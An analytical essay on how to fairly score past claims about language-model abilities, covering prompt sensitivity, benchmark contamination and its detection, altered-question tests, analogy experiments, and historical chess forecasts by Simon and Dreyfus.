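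In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues later reported a single wording that worked on many questions. They added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, so that the model wrote out its working before it answered. They used text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that Davis and Marcus tested in June 2022. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith problem set, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

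The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most problems of this kind. Someone who had seen only the score of 17.7% could reasonably have said that it was unable to, and they would have been wrong about the model they had tested. A deflationary reader could still object that a person who understands a problem knows when to work through it in steps without being told. That is a fair point about understanding, but it does not show that the model was unable to solve the problems.

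The sentence did not always work. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, recalls sending it to Davis, who found a counterexample on his first try. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. Thinking step by step, the model answered that a new cow would take nine months to be born, so the earliest date was nine months away.

Davis (2022) tried other wordings in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. When he asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, the model correctly said no. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the original question, which assumed the cow would come back. Davis says he cherry-picked the list somewhat for failures and left out about ten right answers to another story. His examples show that the added sentence can fail, but not how often it does.

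Extra instructions can even make a model do worse. In another of Davis's experiments, the prompt included instructions to notice illogical questions and explain what was wrong with them. GPT-3 then called an ordinary request for advice about growing delphiniums illogical.

The format of an answer can also affect its score. In the comparison AIwire reported, GPT-4 had begun to put extra characters around its code by June 2023. The researchers thought these characters might help a browser display the code, but the characters also stopped it from running. A tester who ran the answers unedited would have recorded a loss of programming ability, even though a user could have fixed the problem by deleting a few characters.

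Eliciting a model's abilities well takes time with the model, and Marcus and Davis had very little. OpenAI did not give them access to GPT-3 in 2020, although it gave access to many journalists. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Marcus writes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman promised to invite them and never did, and that they felt they could not ask too much of the people who helped. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021.

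In their 2020 article, Marcus and Davis warned that they might have missed more serious problems because they had so few examples. They also had little chance to find wordings that worked, whereas Alexander had access through OpenAI and could try again whenever an answer looked wrong. A scorer who marks one of the 2020 denials as mistaken should note that OpenAI, which built the model, had kept its critics from testing it properly.

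### Running a fair re-test

A fair re-test includes the old successes as well as the old failures, adds new questions of the same kinds, and reports gains and losses separately. Marcus argued in 2022 that whether the general weaknesses remain matters much more than whether particular prompts still fail. If he is right, correct answers to his old prompts do not settle whether the weaknesses remain, but he would also have to accept good results on new questions as evidence against him.

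Each prompt needs several runs. With one run for each of 80 prompts and a success rate near 50%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 5.6 percentage points, so the five-point rise that Davis and Marcus found could easily be chance. More runs would also show whether the model always fails an item or gets it right half the time.

Testers should give both models the same settings, the same limit on answer length and the same number of attempts at rewording. One set of graders should mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A 2022 example about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court shows why this is needed. The answer Alexander got and the one Davis and Marcus got began with almost the same 15 words. Alexander gave his answer half a point, while Davis and Marcus marked theirs as a failure because it went on to suggest that a court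 might allow bathing suits in hot weather.

Testers also need access to the old model so they can try the new prompts on it. Suppose a newer model solves a problem when prompted with "Let's think step by step". If the old model also solves it with that prompt, the original denial was wrong about the old model. If the old model still fails after many attempts, the denial looks sound, and the newer model has probably gained an ability. Researchers can still run this check on GPT-2 because OpenAI published the model. When a company withdraws a model that only it can run, outsiders have only the answers that people saved, and can't find out what a better prompt would have produced.

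## Success on tests that may have been in the training data

GPT-4 got all 15 of Marcus's old prompts right, far too good a score to be luck. But the prompts had been on the internet since 2020, so they may have been in its training data. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can let a model answer a question without having the ability that the question tests.

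Unnoticed contamination helps inflationary readers because it makes models look more capable than they are. Deflationary readers benefit if they can dismiss any good result by saying that the test was probably in the training data, without having to show it.

### How test items get into training data

The most obvious way for a test to enter the training data is as a verbatim copy. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and they may pick up the file in which researchers published the test and its answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes less direct routes. Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions discuss the problems in a test and preserve their structure. The questions and answers that developers use later in training may closely resemble those in a test. Some developers also add test items on purpose to rank higher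 on a leaderboard.

Altered copies of test items in the training data can also inflate a score. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports experiments in which training on test items with masked words or added noise raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

Restricting access to a test only partly protects against contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new tests into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. Even a restricted test can reach a new model indirectly, for example when developers train the new model on another model's output.

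Developers can also train a model to overcome a weakness that critics have pointed out. Suppose a critic shows that a model loses track of objects in stories, and the developer pays people to write a thousand training stories about lost keys. The next model's higher score is misleading unless the model can also follow other objects in other kinds of stories, which would show that it has gained an ability. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, compares such training to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes the scores worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks.

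### Had GPT-4 seen Marcus's prompts?

When the GPT-4 result appeared in 2023, one reader objected that Marcus had recently warned against testing GPT models on well-known examples verbatim, because those were almost certainly in the training data. The reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had included Marcus's questions deliberately. The person who ran the test replied that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded prompts. When asked for specific prompts Marcus had used, GPT-4 did not seem to give real ones.

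These checks are weak because they use only two or three prompts, and a reworded prompt is still very similar to the original. A model may also be unable to identify the source of a text that affected its answers.

Another reader argued that GPT-4 would surely have done better on Marcus's questions if OpenAI had written training examples based on them. If OpenAI had only collected web pages about the prompts, the benefit was less obvious, because those pages mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers. A model that only copied familiar text should have repeated the mistakes. To learn the right answer from a page that makes fun of a wrong one, a model would have to learn more intelligently than Marcus said these models could.

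This is a good but incomplete reply to the suggestion that GPT-4 was simply copying. The full list that Marcus and Davis put online also included GPT-3's successes, and critics who publish a wrong answer often explain what a sensible one would be. Outsiders can't tell which of these pages GPT-4 was trained on. Both readers thought that similar but different questions would give more trustworthy evidence.

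### How much a leak weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a possible leak matters. Suppose a scorer starts by thinking that a model is as likely as not to have some capacity. A model with the capacity would pass a fresh item 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time, through luck or a shortcut. If the model passes, the probability that it has the capacity becomes:

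0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that half the items have leaked, and that a model without the capacity passes leaked items 90% of the time. A scorer who doesn't know which items have leaked should expect such a model to pass at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A pass then raises the probability that a model has the capacity only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55) ≈ 0.62. If the scorer knew that the item had leaked, a pass would leave the probability at 0.5, because models with and without the capacity would be equally likely to pass.

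More items would solve the problem if they had leaked independently of one another. Ten passes in a row would then raise the probability to about 0.99. But tests often leak as a whole, because all the questions are in one file or article. If there is a 50% chance that all ten leaked and a 50% chance that none did, ten passes raise the probability only to 0.67, and a thousand passes would raise it no further. One more pass on a question that is certain to be new would raise it to 0.90.

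Marcus's prompts came from a few widely read articles, so they could easily have leaked together. In that case, GPT-4's 15 correct answers are weaker evidence than 15 separate successes would be. But the effect of a leak also depends on whether the leaked text contained correct answers, as the calculation assumes. If it contained wrong answers, and a model without the capacity copied them and passed only 10% of the time, the probability that the model has the capacity would rise to 0.86 after a single pass on a half-leaked test, slightly higher than after a pass on a fresh item.

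### Looking for copies

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also occur in a test, and remove the documents that contain them. The search finds verbatim copies but misses many paraphrases. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that translations of test items also escape this kind of matching. Outsiders usually cannot run the search, because most leading companies don't publish their training data.

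Outsiders can instead look at the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a test, which should be higher if the model has seen the text before. The signal is often faint. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that in modern models it can be hard to tell which texts were in the training data, and that small changes of wording can change the result. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, later training on people's preferences also erases the usual signals.

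An order-sensitivity test uses the order of a published test's questions to check whether a model was trained on the file. A tester can compare the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to the file in 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other, so the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100.

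This test works only if the model's owner lets testers see the probabilities. It misses paraphrases and items that leaked separately, and it gives false alarms if the published order is meaningful, as when questions are grouped by topic. Changing the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question is a different test. Fodor cites a study in which doing that changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. A model whose accuracy changes that much is unreliable, but it may just tend to choose whichever answer comes first, which would not be a sign of contamination.

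A more direct check is to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports such a check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's repair or exact details of the task description. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same.

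OpenAI had first become suspicious because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software introduced it. A programmer who knew the software well might have remembered this too, so the example shows that GPT-5.2 had useful background knowledge but does not show that it had memorised the answer.

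A model that recites a text must have seen it, but recitation doesn't show how many points this added to the model's score. A model that fails to recite a text may still have learned from it. SWE-bench Verified also had faulty tasks, which counted against the models. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found that 59.4% had problems that made them extremely difficult or impossible. The scores can still be used to grade the 2025 survey's forecast for this test fairly, since the forecast was about the score itself, but they are a poor measure of how well models could program.

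OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on it in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had checks so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. In others, the models may have guessed a requirement that the instructions left out, or seen it in training.

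### Writing new questions

Testers can write new questions that match the old ones and check whether scores fall, instead of searching for copies. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of word problems on which "Let's think step by step" had helped GPT-3. They had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models. After several rounds of checks, they kept 1,205, which they called GSM1k.

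The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. These results contradict the claim that the models could only recite answers to school arithmetic, but they support the complaint that published scores overstated some models' ability.

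Zhang and colleagues doubt that the companies behind the leading models simply cleaned their data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they consider it unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen some of the answers.

They also found that contamination and inflated scores do not always go together. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but scored only slightly lower on GSM1k. Another model had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the GSM8K questions the unusually high probabilities that would have suggested they were in its training data. Developers can inflate a score without any leak, for example by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on a well-known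 test.

New questions are expensive to write and do not stay new. Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to outside companies to test models that only those companies could run. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025, after which it could enter later models' training data.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a separate experiment, they added a remark that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

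| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. But Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that the score on the original problems is also uncertain. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. The models also all answered the same 100 problems. If the numbers in the original problems were slightly easier to work with, most models would do worse on the new versions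 even without contamination.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem should get it right every time, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. This view supports their argument that the models reason unreliably, but it does not show that the original questions had leaked into the training data.

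The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops, but they test something other than contamination. A model could solve the original problem without having seen it and still treat every number in a question as relevant. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might reasonably leave out the donated items too.

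Changing the numbers in a question also leaves its form intact, and a model may have learned that form. Testers can instead generate entirely new questions. Fodor reports that in one test GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions but only 26% of the newly generated ones. That gap measures contamination only if both sets of questions were equally hard, so testers have to keep the difficulty the same.

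Questions that first appeared after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. Using them is a simple safeguard, but testers have to rely on the company for that date, and a new question may still closely resemble an old one.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

A dispute over GPT-3 shows why a drop on altered questions can be hard to interpret. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In another, which Webb and colleagues invented, the solver has to fill in the missing entry in a grid of digits that follows a rule. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it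 could solve new analogy problems without specific training.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, which contained many ordinary alphabetical sequences. When they tested it with a shuffled alphabet, it did worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell made a similar criticism in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*.

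Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended their earlier tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and told the solver the new order. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 averaged 49%, and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet.

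Webb and colleagues answered the earlier criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They pointed out that GPT-3 could not have found the digit grids online, because they had invented the grids for the study. They also argued that a shuffled alphabet tests more than analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as people did.

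Webb and colleagues also checked their own result for contamination. Hodel and West had published their problems before December 2023, when the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, so the problems might have been in that data. Webb and colleagues made a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on it. They also tested an older version without code, whose training data ended in April 2023, before the problems were published, and it did about as badly as the newer version without code. Exposure to the problems therefore can't explain why GPT-4 did better with code.

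Their case for the counting explanation is weaker. They told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, but GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well. Writing out the steps may have helped by itself, as it had on arithmetic problems, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from counting. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, and some of the simplest problems require no more counting than that.

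Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit grids too. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, whose accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. Moving the blank from its usual place at the end reduced its accuracy to 48%, while people did slightly better than before. This drop may be partly due to the format, because a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, but has to fill an earlier one after reading what follows it. Counting is not an obvious explanation for the drop.

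Neither side was entirely right. GPT-3 solved a kind of problem that did not exist before the study, so it was not just repeating published answers. But the models relied on familiar formats much more than people did. A scorer could accept that GPT-3 solved analogy problems in the original formats but reject the claim that its ability was as general as a person's. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) repeated the original study with another model and confirmed the results for the digit grids, which supports the narrower claim.

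Newer models can also pass a test by using a rule the testers did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 puzzles about coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% when the grids were written as numbers, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. The models also had to state the rule they had found. Their rules sometimes depended on accidental features, such as which number stood for which colour. They captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did.

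When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures and had no tools, its accuracy was only about 6%. Yet a substantial share of the rules that models gave for the pictures were the intended ones, and the models had trouble applying them. Accuracy alone understated the models' ability on the picture version of the task and overstated it on the other version. Accuracy can mislead in this way even when the questions are entirely new.

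### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026 AI solved some open problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the training data could not have contained the solutions. It did contain earlier work on them and much other mathematics, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and we don't say that they had already seen the answer.

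A correct proof is also very hard to produce by luck. Suppose a model with the necessary ability would solve a given open problem only 5% of the time, and a model without it would do so once in 10,000 attempts. A single success would then raise the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to 0.998. Failures on many other open problems would limit how general that ability can be, but they wouldn't cancel the evidence from the success.

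Fodor criticises FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems, because graders check only the final number, which a model might reach by faulty reasoning. A proof does not have this weakness, since every step has to follow from the ones before. There is still a small risk that a problem thought to be open was solved in an old, forgotten paper. Experts should search for such a paper when the problem is obscure, but they are very unlikely to have all overlooked a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem.

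The 2026 results therefore refute the claim that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data. They are still compatible with the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who had described earlier AI proofs as fast search and recombination of known techniques, because that view does not require the answer to have existed already. Fodor makes a similar point about chess, Go and automated theorem proving, which machines managed without general cognitive abilities even though people need intelligence for them.

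These critics expect a model without understanding to find such proofs about as often as a model with it. If they are right, a new proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability but hardly any evidence of understanding. To make their view testable, they would have to name a task that a model without understanding could not do. For example, they might ask it to identify which assumptions a proof needs, or to repair the proof after one of them changes. Testers would have to use a recent proof, because online discussion of a famous one can put the answers in later models' training data.

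## Claims about present systems read as claims about their successors

The proofs of 2026 came from that year's models, so someone who wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 could not prove an important theorem may well have been right. The proofs do refute the claim that no language model would ever prove one. But people shorten both claims to "AI can't do mathematics", and then nobody can tell whether the proofs refute what was originally written.

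### Three scopes

Denials differ in scope. The narrowest cover one model at one date, such as GPT-2 in December 2019. Others cover a class of systems, such as all networks trained only to predict text. The widest cover any machine, no matter who builds it or when.

The table shows how later events bear on denials of each scope, with writing a working computer program as the disputed capacity.

| Later event | "GPT-2 can't do it" | "No network trained only to predict text can do it" | "No machine will ever do it" |
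|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a prompt that gets GPT-2 to do it | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| A larger network trained only to predict text does it | No effect | Refuted | Refuted |
| A model with other training or extra tools does it | No effect | No effect | Refuted |
| Larger networks trained only to predict text keep failing | No effect | Some support | Hardly any support |

If a critic tests a model and concludes that it lacks a capacity, that conclusion can still be true when a successor has the capacity. The successor's success refutes only the broader claim that no system can ever have it.

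The same logic applies to people who credit a model with too much. Suppose someone said in 2020 that GPT-3 understood how physical objects behave, and a model released in 2026 turns out to understand this. The 2020 claim is still false unless GPT-3 understood it too. The person was describing GPT-3, not forecasting what later models would do, so the 2026 model is no reason to call them ahead of the times.

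Claims without dates cause a different problem. A single success would refute "no machine will ever do this" and confirm "some machine will do this one day", but no number of failures can settle either claim. On a scorecard full of undated claims, only the inflationary side can gain over time. Adding a date, such as "not before 2030", allows either side to win.

### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller made a claim about GPT-2 and a claim about all pure language models in the same sentence. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, they had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once it continued with a story and gave no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2's current capability "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

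Results from later models cannot refute the claim about GPT-2, but the evidence for it was thin. If GPT-2 had a probability p of answering "eight" on each attempt, it would miss five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is below 5% only if p is above about 45%. Five misses are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 did not usually get the sum right, but a model that got it right a third of the time would still miss all five about 13% of the time.

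Bender and Koller also used a version about half the size of the largest GPT-2, and their prompt could easily have been the start of a scene in a novel. One completion turned into a conversation between Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. A few solved sums at the start of the prompt might have made it clearer what kind of text should follow. The claim about GPT-2 is probably right, and anyone can still test it by running the model.

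The claim about every pure language model was wrong. Bender and Koller defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and GPT-3, as OpenAI first described it, fits that definition. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, about six weeks before the conference where Bender and Koller presented theirs. When the prompt included some solved examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones, and only about 9% of five-digit ones.

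GPT-3 does not seem to have memorised the answers, though a defender might suspect that it had. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from its test and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failures to carry a one, which one would expect from faulty calculation rather than faulty recall.

GPT-3 got about 77% of two-digit additions right even with no solved examples in the prompt. This result counts against another possible objection, that solved examples gave the model more than form to work with. Bender and Koller allowed that a prompt that declares what certain words stand for might supply a signal "that goes beyond pure form", and one could object that solved examples do the same.

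A defender could also say that GPT-3 produced the right numerals without connecting them to numbers. Bender and Koller had introduced the sum as a task that requires a system to interpret language "into an external world". However, their evidence that GPT-2 could not do this was its wrong answers, so GPT-3's right answers have to count as evidence that it could. Bender has since called the phrase "stochastic parrot" a description rather than a hypothesis, but the sentence in the appendix predicts what a class of systems will fail to do.

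Arithmetic was a risky example for the paper's argument because the web is full of sums printed next to their answers, so a program that learns to predict such text gets a lot of practice at adding. The main part of the paper describes a stricter case, in which a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. A model trained on the ordinary web has seen many programs alongside their results, so its success at this task would not refute the paper's claim about a model trained only on code.

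### Whether today's models are still "pure"

Under Bender and Koller's definition, the chatbots of 2026 are not language models, because developers have also trained them on feedback and, in many cases, images. If such a chatbot adds two 20-digit numbers correctly, that doesn't test a claim about systems trained only to predict text.

Tools complicate the matter further. When a chatbot sends a sum to a calculator and reports the result, it shows that the product can add. It also shows the network's ability to recognise a sum and enter it correctly, but not that the network can add without help.

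Both sides can exploit loose use of the term "language model". An inflationary reader can call every system a language model and use a 2026 product to refute a claim about the bare networks of 2020. A deflationary reader can decide that any system that succeeds was not a pure language model. The scorer can prevent both errors by sorting the models by their training before looking at their results.

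Testing the network as it was before its further training would be better still. Developers usually keep that version. Even that comparison is less clean than it was in 2020, because the web now contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote, so a new network trained only to predict text learns partly from models that had other kinds of training.

### Chess

Readers confused claims about present and future machines long before language models existed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He also said that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". The forecast failed, since no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Simon's other remark was about the machines of 1957,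 so Deep Blue's win doesn't make it true.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became Simon's best-known critic. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared Simon's forecasts with what programs could do by then. In October 1960, a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the forecast championship was only two years away.

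In June 1966 The New Yorker quoted Simon's forecast and wrote that, according to Dreyfus, computers "can't, and won't". Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, point out that the phrase has two meanings. It was correct if it meant that no computer would win the championship within Simon's ten years, but wrong if it meant that none ever would.

Most later accounts used the wider meaning. Newsweek reported in 1997 that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, which turned a report of one lost game into a claim about all computers. In a 2017 interview, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said Dreyfus had claimed that computers would never play good chess.

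In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, had arranged the match. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reports that a newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. The newsletter had also left out the word "Still", which ties the sentence to 1965.

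Dreyfus was right about this. Whether his sentence was true doesn't depend on a program that became strong after he wrote it. To check it, a scorer needs to know how well programs played in 1965, and there is some room for doubt about that. Four pages earlier in the report, Dreyfus quoted a description of a 1957 IBM program that played two "passable amateur games". But he also quoted Simon and his colleagues, who called the chess of three early programs "mediocre", and he judged the latest attempt at MIT no better.

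### What Dreyfus did forecast

The day after Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus said on television that he had held from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams found support for this in the 1965 report. The report accepts that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and chess is such a problem. Dreyfus therefore did not deny that computers could, in principle, play chess at that level.

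He was much more pessimistic about what computers could do in practice. The report classes chess as an "uncomputable" game. Martin and Williams explain this by going through the methods a programmer might use:

- **Trying everything.** The computer could follow every possible line of play to the end. The engineer Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no computer could do this.
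- **A mathematical shortcut.** In nim, a game in which players take matchsticks from rows, a short calculation gives the winning move. Nobody knew of anything similar for chess.
- **Rules of thumb.** The computer could use rules from expert players to ignore pointless moves and study the promising ones. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts recognise promising moves through long practice and cannot put that skill into rules.

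Martin and Williams conclude that calling chess uncomputable did not mean that computers would never play it well. That is a fair reading of the word, but Dreyfus made stronger claims elsewhere in the report. In its summary, he divided intelligent activities into four types and wrote that significant developments in two of them, including the type that covered chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He also wrote that digital computers were near the limit of what they could achieve.

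These are claims about the future of a whole class of machines. Deep Blue was a digital computer, so the forecast was wrong about chess, though not because Dreyfus had misunderstood chess masters. Deep Blue combined an enormous search with a record of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program could give extra credit to moves that had worked well, and it sometimes played such a move without searching at all. As Martin and Williams see it, Deep Blue used what experts had done without anyone having to put their skill into rules. Dreyfus could have been right about how people play and still wrong about what a computer needs.

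Papert had noticed another gap in Dreyfus's argument. Even if past failures showed that a task was too hard for the computers of the time, a machine with a million times their capacity might manage it. Dreyfus had written that only experiments could show how far AI would get with faster machines and clever programming. Critics who quote his forecast should include that qualification, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that progress "must await" a different sort of computer.

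Mac Hack made the forecast harder to defend even in 1967. If the program was a significant development, Dreyfus had already been wrong. If it was not, Papert argued, the boundary might lie beyond the ability of most human players, and in that case researchers who aimed at ordinary human competence were not deluded.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, called the 1965 sentence about amateur chess "a correct report of the state of the art". He described himself as a rank amateur and acknowledged that Mac Hack had beaten him. But he also reported that the program had lost all its tournament games for two years and seemed to have stopped improving, which he said was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. That explanation turned a report on one program into a forecast about its successors, which kept improving until one beat Kasparov.

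He worded another forecast so loosely that it would fit almost any program, which makes it almost impossible to score. He said that how far programs using rules of thumb could go in games like chess was an empirical question, but that they were bound to run into difficulties "sooner or later".

### Praise that came too early

Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, made the opposite mistake. Dreyfus quotes him as writing in October 1968 that "today machines can play chess at championship level". The chess program Mac Hack had won only a few tournament games by then, and four years later Dreyfus still rated the best computer as a class C amateur at most. Michie's claim about the machines of 1968 was false, and Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 did not make it true.

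Michie wrote "today", so his claim can't be defended as merely early. Marking Dreyfus's 1965 sentence wrong because of Mac Hack, and Michie's right because of Deep Blue, misreads both as claims about later systems, and both misreadings favour the inflationary side.

Michie's line comes from an opponent's book, so a scorer should read the original article before giving a final mark. Papert caught Dreyfus leaving out an important qualification in a similar case. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly until some point in the middle game. He omitted Wiener's next sentence, which said that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong and commit absurdities".

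People on the inflationary side also weaken forecasts after they are made. At a meeting in November 1966, a year before Simon's chess forecast was due, Papert defended it as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered "a possible goal for the near future". A goal can be reasonable even if nobody reaches it, but Simon had said that a computer would be champion, and a scorer should judge that claim.

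### When a criticism implies a forecast

Papert did not accept that Dreyfus had merely stated a fact about amateur chess. He asked whether it was a fact "with an intention and a significance", and whether Dreyfus would have mentioned it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. In a footnote, he pointed out that "no program can" might mean either that no such program exists or that none is possible.

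The sentence appeared under the heading "Signs of stagnation", in a report that went on to argue that researchers should change direction. It was therefore evidence for a forecast, though not a forecast itself. A scorer can mark the evidence and the forecast separately. The description of the 1965 chess programs was roughly right, and the conclusion Dreyfus drew from it was wrong.

Criticism of current language models often implies a claim about later ones. In his January 2020 essay on GPT-2's failures, Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. The failures would have been a poor reason for this advice if he had been sure that the next, larger model would correct them, so the advice implies some expectation that they, or a weakness behind them, would last.

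A critic can recommend funding alternatives to larger models without believing that larger models will never succeed. A funder who thinks there is a 70% chance that larger models will overcome a weakness may still want to spend some money on alternatives in case they don't. Someone may also prefer a different approach because it would be cheaper or easier to check. To score such advice, it helps to know how much money the critic wanted to move and how confident they were, but critics rarely say.

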